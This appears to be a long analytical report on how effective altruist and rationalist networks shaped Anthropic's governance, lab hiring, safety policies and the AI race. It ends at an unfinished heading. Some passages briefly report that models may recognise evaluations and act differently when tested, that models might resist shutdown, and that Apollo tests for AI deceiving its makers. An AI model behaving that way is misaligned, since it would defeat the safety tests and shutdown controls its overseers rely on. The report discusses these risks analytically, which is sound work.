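Critics who worry about AI risk mostly complain that the trust has lost its expertise in AI safety. Christiano and Matheny were its specialists, and nobody with a comparable background has replaced them. Kingston thought the members in office before Stubbs joined might understand foreign policy and economic disruption well, but seemed less equipped to handle a loss of control over AI. The blogger thezvi concluded that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

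The complaint that the trustees lack AI expertise is reasonable, but their main job is to choose directors. Someone who has chaired the Federal Reserve may be better than a neural network researcher at recognising a director who will stand up to a powerful chief executive. The lack of expertise matters more when the trustees must decide whether their directors were right about a dangerous model. They could hire experts, but they would first have to recognise that they needed advice.

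When Cuéllar joined the trust, its chair, Shah, said that it needed leaders who understood how AI was changing geopolitical competition. That explains why the trust recruited Cuéllar, and perhaps Fontaine, who had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, but not why none of its five seats has gone to a specialist in controlling AI since Christiano left.

Investors have the opposite worry, that the trust and the founders may care too little about profit. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that the trust's and founders' interests could differ from those of other shareholders, and that its structure had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put growing pressure on this structure.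 Demand for the shares was still strong enough for Anthropic to price them above its target range of $70 to $78.

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, had to reassure investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. The structure partly supports him, since the trustees can dismiss only directors. But the directors they elect could form a majority and vote the chief executive out, and the trustees could replace any who refused. The founders and employees can overrule the trust, which is a better protection against a repeat of OpenAI's crisis but also the main reason to doubt that the trust could stop them.

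The company defends the founders' power by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They may well be, since they have stayed together for five years and own nearly equal stakes, so none of them dominates the others as Musk does at SpaceX. But this defense holds only if the founders keep putting the mission first, and the trust exists in case they stop doing so.

### Where the founders' money may go

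The founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares was worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to the Associated Press. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts their combined stakes at nearly $150 billion, which would make the promise worth nearly $120 billion. The lower figure is about 14 times what Coefficient Giving and its predecessor have directed to all causes since 2014. If the founders gave 5% of that $112 billion to work on AI risk, it would come to $5.6 billion.

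Besides the founders, Anthropic and its employees are likely donors. The company plans to set aside 5% of its shares for a Public Benefit Fund, and it matches gifts of stock from its 5,300 employees. Many of them know effective altruist charities well, and Coefficient Giving has reorganised to attract donors like them. Since late 2025 it has offered separate funds for global health, animal welfare, AI safety and other causes, for people who want to give more than $250,000 a year. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for this kind of work.

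In 2021 Tallinn and Moskovitz, two of the biggest donors to work on AI risk, helped fund Anthropic. Within a few years, Anthropic's founders and staff may fund much of that work, including research into whether their own company is safe. Donors can influence this work without attaching conditions, because a charity that needs money next year can guess which conclusions its largest donors would prefer.

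This could do the most damage to outside review. In the 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recommends that AI companies commission independent bodies to check their safety claims, and it requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Transformer suggests that an organisation like METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, might do this. But Karnofsky himself pointed out on LessWrong that many Anthropic employees are socially part of the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for potential reviewers. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic stock may therefore still depend on donations from people who own a lot of it.

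The groups most hostile to the company would probably get little of the money. Transformer doubts that much of it will reach MIRI, which wants a halt, or PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has already accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. Her accusation doesn't prove a motive, since funders turn down groups for many reasons. But Anthropic's employees could leave such groups unfunded without planning to, because most of them presumably think the company should exist and will tend to give to charities that agree.

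The money may not arrive, and effective altruists may not get most of it if it does. The Associated Press cites Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". The shares could also lose much of their value before anyone donates them. According to the US Treasury secretary, at least one founder plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a government children's savings programme with no connection to effective altruism. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the founders may have to wait until that November.

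## How many people at the labs have such ties, and does it show in how the labs work?

Nobody has counted the people at the labs with ties to the rationalists or to effective altruism. The best figure comes from one conference in early 2026, for which nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered, a little over 1% of the company's staff. The true share with such ties is almost certainly higher. The two movements have visibly shaped how the labs find safety researchers, test their models and describe the dangers of AI. They have had less influence when caution would have meant falling behind a competitor.

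### A count from one conference

The conference was an effective altruist event in San Francisco in February 2026. Three of Anthropic's registrants were recruiters, according to Transformer, and the company had more than twice as many people on the list as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined, so those four must have had fewer than 15 between them.

Anthropic had roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026), so 30 registrants would be 1.3% of its staff. Sci-Tech Today's *How Many People Work In Anthropic Statistics By Revenue And Region (2026)* (2026) gives a higher estimate of 3,013 from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, which would lower the share to 1.0%. Revelio's estimate is probably too high, since it put Anthropic at 1,314 employees at the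 end of 2024, when the company had about 940, according to *Anthropic Aktie*, a German stock-market report that draws on the prospectus.

The same calculation isn't possible for the other labs without equally recent headcounts. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* put OpenAI at 770 people and Anthropic at 300 in 2023, and the four rivals together almost certainly still employ more people than Anthropic. If so, Anthropic's lead at the conference was even larger per employee than in raw numbers. Geography may explain part of the gap, since DeepMind is headquartered in London, but OpenAI, like Anthropic, is in San Francisco.

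A list of conference registrants is a poor guide to what people believe. It includes people who attend to recruit, look for a job or see friends. The larger error is that it leaves out many sympathisers, because most people who sympathise with a movement will miss any particular conference. If one in three of Anthropic's sympathisers registered, there were about 90 of them, or 4% of the staff. If one in twenty did, there were 600, or 26%. The list can't be used to choose between these figures.

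Other counts don't show how many people at the labs have such ties either. According to Transformer, "dozens, if not hundreds" of Anthropic's employees have almost certainly signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Two hundred would be about 9% of the staff, but the number is a guess, and the pledge is only a promise to give to charity. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which effective altruists were 32 on average and mostly male, white and left-leaning, but it gives no figures for where they work. Counting employees who worry about AI wouldn't measure ties either, because many of the more than a thousand lab employees who had signed a letter about the pace of AI development by July 2026 may have no connection to either movement.

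The share of Anthropic staff with such ties has probably been falling. By September 2026 the company had around 5,300 employees, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, so at least four in five had joined since the end of 2024. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the workforce in a year, because sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. People hired into sales are less likely to have ties to the rationalist community. But a small share of staff can still have a lot of influence if it includes the president and the person who rewrote the safety policy.

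### From reading group to lab

Surveys of people who already work on AI risk don't show how many of them work at a lab, but they help explain how these people came to do this work. A team of 11 at Coefficient Giving tries to draw talented people into work on catastrophic risks, and it gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In 2023 the team asked 329 people who worked in the field or seemed likely to, including employees of AI labs, to name the four biggest influences on their careers. Asya published the results in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*.

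| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruist conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |

In all, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team chose the respondents, partly to find out whether its own grants had worked. People who reached a lab through an ordinary computer science degree and a job advert were less likely to receive the survey. Still, the respondents listed their influences without prompting, and student groups ranked far above the famous writers.

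One of Asya's case studies describes a Harvard student who joined a frontier lab. As a freshman, he received a copy of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and joined a group of seven to ten people who discussed the subject every week. He then attended a long workshop in California and a training camp on the inner workings of neural networks, and interned at Redwood Research, a safety non-profit. He also ran Harvard's AI safety group and worked with the Alignment Research Center. Several people then convinced him to join OpenAI.

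Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, received about 20 times as many applications as three years earlier and is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours*, a machine-compiled page that deserves some caution, says that 78% of MATS alumni work on alignment and that Anthropic's own fellowship leads to a full-time job for more than 40% of its fellows. It also credits 80,000 Hours with over 3,000 significant changes of career plan. People who change their plans don't necessarily take jobs at labs, however, and none of these figures shows how many people the labs would have hired anyway.

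Asya quotes a grantmaker who had benefited from a fellowship and a career grant: "I probably would've eventually found my way into AI governance work regardless." The programmes made it happen much sooner. That may be their usual effect, and it would have mattered most when the labs were small and hardly anybody else wanted to work on AI safety. Anthropic no longer needs reading groups to attract applicants, as it spends more than $107,000 a month per employee, nearly two-thirds of it in stock.

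Experienced professionals now also try to enter the field from other careers. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 who were making serious efforts to do so. Such newcomers may find it harder to get in than people who already know someone in the field. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for his own team, told Transformer that he had to do extra work to vet a stranger who applied, whereas with someone he knew "it's just so much easier".

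### Safety policies and the people who test models

The clearest effect on the labs' methods is the use of safety policies tied to what a model can do. The best-known example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The company names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon. It tests each new model for these abilities and commits in advance to stronger safeguards for any model that has them. This lets people agree on what to do if dangerous AI arrives, even if they disagree about when it will.

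METR developed and promoted the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, when it was still a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within a year. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. The network therefore supplied the idea and many of the people who could carry out the tests these policies call for.

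Apollo Research, another group that tests models, came out of the same network. Somebody gave its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He later paused a doctorate to join MATS, where he concluded that AI systems that deceive their makers were the biggest problem. He saw that nobody was testing for them and started Apollo.

But a company can have reasons to test a dangerous product before selling it even without effective altruists on its staff. Drug makers do it, and a lab that expects regulation has good reason to show that it can regulate itself. OpenAI and DeepMind wrote such policies even though, judging by the conference, they employ fewer people from the movement, so the methods have evidently spread beyond the people who invented them.

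The method also has a serious weakness. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that models may be aware of its evaluations, and that this creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a policy that depends on the result may not trigger the safeguards.

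Money and friendship can also shape the choice of research methods. Many young safety researchers work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a model does by examining its internal parts. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of this work, so even if the network influences which methods become popular, a large lab can still decide not to follow.

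### A prospectus about extinction

The movements' vocabulary has reached legal documents. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if companies did not develop and deploy it responsibly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The term "existential risk" comes from Bostrom's philosophy, and very few investors would have known it twenty years ago. Anthropic also raises the possibility that models will resist being shut down, which MIRI was worrying about long before Anthropic existed.

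Risk factors took up about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of Anthropic's prospectus, or 31%, compared with about 38 of 277, or 14%, for SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The difference could reflect rationalist influence, but companies list risks mainly so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't warned. A lawyer with no rationalist ties would also advise a company to disclose a danger that its chief executive often discusses. The blogger thezvi thought Anthropic played down the danger in the filing. He found only brief mentions of existential risk and thought the company was trying to sound as normal as possible.

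Forecasts have a more practical effect, because they change what people think is worth doing. A researcher who expects AGI in 20 years has time to wait for peer review. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects it within two years might feel there is no time to write papers. Hobbhahn thinks three months at the frontier are like three years elsewhere. Many safety researchers therefore publish first on LessWrong or in preprints, where colleagues reply within days but few outsiders check the work.

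### Studies of the community

The best-known outside study of this culture is Ahmed and colleagues' *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They examined how the community forms and works through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. In their account, community building and research reinforce each other, because the forums recruit people who write research, and that research gives the forums more to discuss.

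*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, describes the study by Ahmed and her colleagues as an ethnography. According to the paper, they saw the community's influence in its close networks and shared jargon, noted that members rely heavily on trust and reputation, and warned that too many of them might come to think alike.

The study opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, decides to work on AI risk and takes a job building language models at a technology company. The Harvard freshman took nearly the same route. Ahmed and Coefficient Giving therefore agree on how recruitment works, although she presents it as a reason to examine the community's claims and the funder presents it as a success. Their agreement is better evidence than either account alone because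 they have opposite reasons to emphasise it.

Ahmed openly criticizes the ideas she studies. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she said that work on AGI attracts far more funding than work on the everyday harms AI already causes, and that about a fifth of the people on TIME's recent lists of the most influential people in AI came from the safety field. Her criticism doesn't invalidate the study. The more important limit here is that the study describes how a community recruits and persuades, but doesn't compare decisions at a lab full of its members with decisions at a lab without them.

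People inside the field make some of the same complaints. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews between March 2023 and February 2024 in which specialists were asked what mistakes the community had made. Their answers included insularity, too little independent thought, too much reliance on theoretical arguments and neglect of policy. The interviewer had asked them to give their own views without deferring to others. The sample may have been biased, and it left out some important organisations, but the interviewees had little reason to exaggerate the field's faults.

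In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how insular AI safety and AI ethics research are. AI ethics here means work on present harms such as biased decisions. They mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers in the two fields from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two.

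The safety researchers were only slightly more insular than the ethics researchers. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, compared with 68.2% for ethics. Academics usually write with people who study the same thing, so much of this is probably normal specialisation. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers using keywords and a language model, and their "safety" category includes technical work on reliability by people with no tie to the rationalists. They also left out preprints, and so missed much of what the rationalists and the labs write. The results establish a gap between the two research fields but can't show how much of it effective altruism caused.

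### When competition won

Commercial interests have gained influence over what the labs let their researchers publish. Transformer reports that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind restricted publication from around 2022, as they began to turn their research into products. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read drafts for anything unflattering and commented mostly on how a paper would look. A former researcher said the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its dangers. Both spoke anonymously, and there is no count of rejected papers to check their accounts against. But if they are right, a lab can hire many people who worry about AI and still keep the public from hearing much of what those people find.

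Anthropic has sometimes accepted a commercial cost. In April 2026 it withheld its most advanced model, Claude Mythos, from public release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Observer, it gave access to more than 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Nvidia, so they could strengthen their defences. The decision fits the movements' ideas about caution, but it would also suit any company that doesn't want criminals to use its product for hacking, so it is only moderate evidence that ties to the rationalists led to the decision.

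Two months earlier, Anthropic had weakened its most demanding promise. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to stop developing a model if it could not provide adequate safeguards. The version it announced on 24 February 2026 removed that pledge. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

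Suppose Anthropic trains a model with a dangerous ability and needs three more months to make it secure. If its nearest rival is a year behind, Anthropic can take the three months and still be ahead. If the rival is about to release something similar, the new policy does not require Anthropic to wait. But a promise to pause is hardest to keep, and most useful to the public, when a rival is close, because a company with a long lead has much less reason to cut corners.

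Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, already knew the arguments for caution. On LessWrong he argued for approaches that help companies do more to reduce risk without slowing them down. His argument has some force, because if Anthropic alone paused, less careful companies would carry on, which is also the objection to staying out of AI altogether.

Critics suspect motivated reasoning, since Anthropic's employees have a lot of money at stake. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the critics or Karnofsky is right, because both explanations predict that Anthropic would drop the pledge. If the company had the lead its new policy requires and a model it could not make safe, pausing would support Karnofsky's account, and launching the model would support the critics'.

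Anthropic's plans for growth now depend on speed. Citing an amended filing, Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Anthropic told investors that using each version of Claude to help build the next was "continuously accelerating our pace of development" and strengthening its position. In the same document, it warned that this could be a considerable safety risk and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would help manage it. thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

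Anthropic has published one figure for how it divides its resources. Hindustan Times reports that about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. That week may have been unusual, and safety research may need less computing power than training a larger model does. The figure also leaves out staff time. No comparable figure for the other labs has emerged, so we can't tell from this one whether Anthropic's ties to effective altruism lead it to put more resources into safety than its rivals do.

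## Did the ties speed up the race they were meant to make safe?

The ties probably brought DeepMind and OpenAI into being sooner, and the labs probably brought powerful AI forward, though nobody knows by how much. It is much less clear that this did more harm than the labs' safety work did good. The charge that the movements sped up a dangerous race has three premises, and it fails if any of them is false:

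1. The ties brought the labs into being earlier or made them stronger.
2. The labs made powerful AI arrive sooner.
3. The harm of an earlier arrival outweighs the safety work that the ties made possible.

The philosopher Émile Torres argues in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) that there would probably be no AGI race without the people who warned of extinction. Torres says they founded and funded the labs, wrote the essays that made AGI interesting and ran the conferences where researchers met, and compares them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be captain.

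### Altman's remark and Yudkowsky's regret

On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", in a post reprinted in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023). Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

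Altman was at least partly teasing a man who kept accusing his industry of endangering everyone. That same month he posted a selfie of the two of them with the musician Grimes, according to TIME (2023). His remark is good evidence about his own interest in AGI and about OpenAI's beginnings, which he witnessed, but weaker evidence about DeepMind. "More than anyone else" is also hard to take literally, because Altman's own company had launched ChatGPT nine weeks earlier.

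Yudkowsky accepts part of the charge. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares write that they now regard some of MIRI's effects with "ambivalence or regret". They say MIRI introduced Hassabis and Legg to their first major funder at its conference, and they cite Altman's claim about OpenAI. Their account makes the introduction to Thiel more certain, since it comes from the organisation that introduced them. Although MIRI has some reason to exaggerate its importance, it has little reason to invent something it regrets.

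He is much harsher about OpenAI's founders. In a tweet quoted in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion from about 2021, he wrote that the net impact of their lives was their share of the "huge negative impact" of OpenAI's launch, "plus a rounding error". He thought the launch had damaged a "nascent spirit of cooperation". By that standard, his own influence on Altman also did enormous damage.

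In April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new mission was "Death With Dignity", and he then turned from trying to make AI safe to telling people not to build it. In a New York Times profile reprinted as DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, he called OpenAI's management "noticeably worse than the pack" and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better. But he said that these differences didn't matter and that the law should treat all the companies the same.

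### Would the labs have existed anyway?

Of the three companies, DeepMind most needed its early money. Thiel supplied about 70% of its first round when the idea of AGI confused most investors. It is unclear whether the other investors would have put in the rest without him. Torres writes in Salon that without the Singularity Summit, DeepMind might not have got off the ground, "or at least not when it did".

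If Thiel had said no in 2010, DeepMind would much more likely have been delayed than never founded. Hassabis had wanted to build AI since he was a student, and he had already raised money for a games company. By 2013 Google was buying start-ups for their neural network researchers, so investors would have found his plan easier to understand. He might have had to wait two or three years for a comparable offer.

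Yudkowsky's ideas may also have reached DeepMind before the Summit. Torres reports that Legg contributed to SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky started in 2001 to discuss the Singularity, and that the connection between the two men goes back more than two decades. That would date the connection to about when Legg began his doctorate, years before he won his prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute. Legg's participation does not show that Yudkowsky gave him his ambition, since he may have joined the list because the subject already interested him.

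OpenAI owes more to the rationalists' ideas than to their money. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he and Musk had both read Bostrom. Without that fear, they would have had little reason to start a non-profit laboratory to stop Google from controlling AGI, though they might still have started an AI company, because Altman ran Y Combinator and Musk wanted self-driving cars.

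But they could have picked up the fear elsewhere. The mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and Musk says that Larry Page alarmed him. Musk's fear of AI also hasn't stopped him from building it. In early 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems, and four months later he announced xAI. The rationalists probably influenced when OpenAI began and what form it took, but Musk might well have founded some AI lab without them.

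Anthropic's first investors seem the easiest to replace. Tallinn, who led the first round, has said critics wrongly imply that AI would advance much more slowly if he did not invest. He believes that Anthropic could have raised the same amount from venture capitalists, perhaps at a better valuation, but that the founders did not want the profit motive to play a big part in early strategy. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but venture capitalists funded several other companies started by people from OpenAI.

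Tallinn's policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that if AI advances quickly, he will have more money to give away just when it is most needed, but he accepts that it is fair to ask why he invests in something he fears. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of its plans or become biased in its favour.

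Anthropic's founders would have been harder to replace. According to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), they disagreed fundamentally with Altman about how seriously to take the possibility of AI devastating civilisation. If they had not cared about this, they might have stayed at OpenAI. Their departure added a competitor, but losing them may also have slowed OpenAI.

The early sums were small compared with what large companies later invested. The table uses Salon's 2024 figures for Microsoft and Amazon, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both raised far more since then.

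| Lab | Early money | Later corporate money | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | About $2.25 million from Thiel | $600 million that Google paid for the company | 267 to 1 |
| OpenAI | $30 million from Open Philanthropy | $13 billion from Microsoft | 433 to 1 |
| Anthropic | $124 million round led by Tallinn | $4 billion from Amazon | 32 to 1 |

Early donors and investors can matter more than these ratios suggest, because a small early cheque can matter more than a large late one if nobody else would have written it and the company would never have opened. DeepMind may have been in that position in 2010. OpenAI was not, since it had been running for more than a year before Open Philanthropy's grant, and Anthropic probably wasn't either.

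The rationalist community also supplied the labs with workers. The reporter who profiled Yudkowsky for The New York Times routinely meets employees of top AI companies who say that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction inspired their choice of career. Some would have gone into AI anyway, but when few people took AGI seriously, LessWrong readers were unusually willing to work on it.

### Did the labs bring powerful AI forward?

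Much of what made today's AI possible came from outside the movements. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto entered a neural network in an image-recognition contest. Its five best guesses missed the right answer for about 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up. They had trained it on two graphics cards made for video games, which were a cheap source of computing and kept improving. One of the students, Sutskever, helped found OpenAI three years later.

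Google researchers took the next big step in 2017, when they published the transformer, the network design behind modern chatbots and the T in GPT. Several of its inventors worked at Google Brain, which was separate from DeepMind. If DeepMind and OpenAI had never existed, companies would still have had the chips, the evidence that neural networks worked, and the transformer.

OpenAI was unusually willing to spend money on making that design bigger. In a long LessWrong debate about Anthropic's researchers, one critic, drawing heavily on *Empire of AI*, argues that they did more than anybody to make this happen. Dario Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020 he, Kaplan, Brown and McCandlish, four of Anthropic's seven founders, co-wrote "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", which showed that a language model improves predictably as its size, training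 data and training compute increase. Competitors could then estimate what they would gain by spending more.

The critic also argues that Google was in no hurry. Even after GPT-3, Jeff Dean could not persuade its executives to invest much more in language models, and the company treated them as an emergency only after ChatGPT. If this is right, Google might have left the transformer, which it invented, underused for years.

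Participants in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* disagreed about how much difference OpenAI had made. One repeated the familiar complaint that it had given DeepMind a rival and encouraged researchers to publish everything, but conceded that more labs would plausibly have appeared anyway. Another pointed out that DeepMind had far more resources, so if it had built GPT-3 first, it could have scaled the model up faster, leaving less time between the first sign of what AGI would look like and AGI itself.

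Others doubted that there had been much cooperation to destroy. One wrote that humanity could only "kinda sorta" cooperate on nuclear weapons, carbon emissions and vaccines, and that AI was a much harder case. Another argued that publication could slow the race, because a lab that expects its rivals to publish knows it can catch up within weeks or months and so has time to spend on safety. Their opponent in the discussion replied that labs could share information with each other without giving it to everyone else.

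Altman also seems to have thought that OpenAI could hold back competitors. In an email that Willison quotes, he told the board on 1 October 2022 that a step by the company "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and would make it harder for new efforts to get funding. Two months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and rival models and funding for new companies soon multiplied. The email is good evidence that Altman thought about the race, but also that a lab's leader could misjudge it badly.

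The critic on LessWrong thinks OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. A more sympathetic commenter on an effective altruist forum guessed that people with EA or longtermist motives working at OpenAI caused a speedup of six months to three years. Neither gave a method, so their guesses show only that an opponent and a defender both think there was a speedup.

Cheaper computing limits how long the delay could have been. Suppose a training run cost $10 million in 2020 and the price of computing halves every two and a half years. The same run would cost $2.5 million by 2025, and many more groups could afford it. Somebody would probably have tried it by then even if OpenAI had not.

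Some people at the labs argued for moving early. They said that if researchers wait while chips accumulate, progress will come as a sudden jump that leaves society no time to adapt. A critic replies that anyone racing to the bottom could make the same argument, and that Altman undermined it by trying to raise money for vast new chip production.

### The case for working inside the labs

Even if the labs brought AI forward, the harm depends on how much the lost time would have reduced the risk. If each extra year of preparation lowered the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, a lab that brought AGI two years closer would add two points of risk, and its safety staff would have to remove more than two to reduce the risk overall. But if researchers can learn little until powerful systems exist, as Legg thought in 2011, an extra year might lower the risk by only a tenth of a point,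 and the staff would need to remove just over 0.2 points. Nobody has measured any of these numbers, and people who disagree about the labs often disagree about them.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of Claude, its AI model. He thinks the company does more good than harm in expectation, and he feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He argues that a frontier lab can do some things better than outsiders can, such as setting a good example in testing for danger, sharing credible evidence of it and supporting regulation. He also thinks that many proposals for a pause are meant to buy time for safety research, and he would not rely entirely on those that hope to do without it.

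AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises a related argument by Scott Alexander, that criticism from people who care about safety will mostly discourage the most careful companies and so let reckless ones win the race. A reader of Alexander's newer blog, Astral Codex Ten, asked whether at least one company that takes safety seriously should take part if there is a full-on rush towards AGI. Karnofsky defended the grant to OpenAI in much the same way, by comparing OpenAI with the company that might have existed in its place.

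*My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) gives a different reason to think well of OpenAI, which is that releasing helpful products that made obvious mistakes let the public discuss AI and its risks in concrete terms. This is plausible, since ChatGPT gave millions of people their first direct experience of a capable AI model. But the launch also attracted competitors.

### The case against

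The strongest objections apply even to people with good intentions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* asks readers to imagine oil companies and environmentalists going to the same parties, with Greta Thunberg perhaps getting bored of protest and becoming a coal baron. It says AI safety is like this because the people trying to make AI safe and the people making it more powerful are poorly separated. A reply from AI Impacts with the same title argues that this is because both groups want a technological utopia and think AI is the best tool for building it, so safety researchers have less reason to oppose the labs than environmentalists have to oppose oil companies.

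Safety research is also hard to separate from capabilities research. Christiano developed reinforcement learning from human feedback with colleagues including Amodei, partly to make AI systems do what people want. The technique also made language models pleasant enough to sell. The LessWrong critic considers it capabilities work that made the models only superficially safe, whereas Christiano has argued that developing it had little downside. It did help models do what people want and make them easier to sell, but there is no agreed way to weigh these effects against each other.

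An employee who had joined Anthropic in 2021 replied briefly that many of the critic's factual claims were wrong. The employee said they would have quit years ago if the overall picture were right, and that they had written down in advance some grounds for leaving, including a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Another participant asked what could count as a violation if the February 2026 rewrite did not. A private list may help an employee hold to their own standards, but it does little to restrain a company that can change the policy.

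Another defender argued that critics greatly overvalued delaying AI. On this view, if everyone who worries about AI refuses to work on its capabilities, progress slows only a little, and the work is mainly left to researchers who care less about the danger. The argument is strongest when careful people are easy to replace. If they are unusually talented, as Anthropic's founders seem to have been, their absence might slow the work considerably.

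Carlsmith concedes much of the case against. He puts the chance that the technology will destroy humanity's entire future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic could play an important part in this. He believes no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The only viable justification he sees for trying is that somebody else might do it anyway. He thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race even if no one else does, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

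He also worries that a salary and shares could bias his judgement, that colleagues could change his views, and that his presence could lead outsiders to trust Anthropic too much. He and the company agreed that it must approve what he publishes about his work there, but not his other writing. He also plans to manage his finances so that he can afford to leave. These precautions are sensible, but if his judgement shifts, he may not notice when he should use them.

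### Where the charge is weakest

The claim that the harm outweighs the safety work is the weakest of the three premises. Emails, investments and firsthand accounts show that the ties helped start the labs. The evidence that the labs sped up AI is weaker, but it includes published research and a visible rush after ChatGPT. To show that the ties did more harm than good, a critic must also know how dangerous AI is, how much an extra year would have helped and how the technology would have developed if others had built it. Defenders of the labs would need to know the same things to show that the ties did more good than harm.

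Better records could change some of these conclusions. If Google's internal plans from 2018 to 2022 showed that it was about to release its own chatbot, OpenAI's effect on the timing would shrink to months. If they showed that executives had shelved it indefinitely, the critics' estimate of several years would look much more reasonable. If records showed that DeepMind had turned down an offer from another investor in 2010, Thiel's investment, and therefore MIRI's introduction, would look far less important.

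The labs' future behaviour would be better evidence about safety. Carlsmith's case would be much stronger if a lab gave up a profitable model because its own researchers thought it unsafe, and its competitors then held back too. The opposing case would be stronger if a lab launched a model over its researchers' objections and those researchers stayed.

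## Are the ties a conflict of interest or a coordinated campaign?

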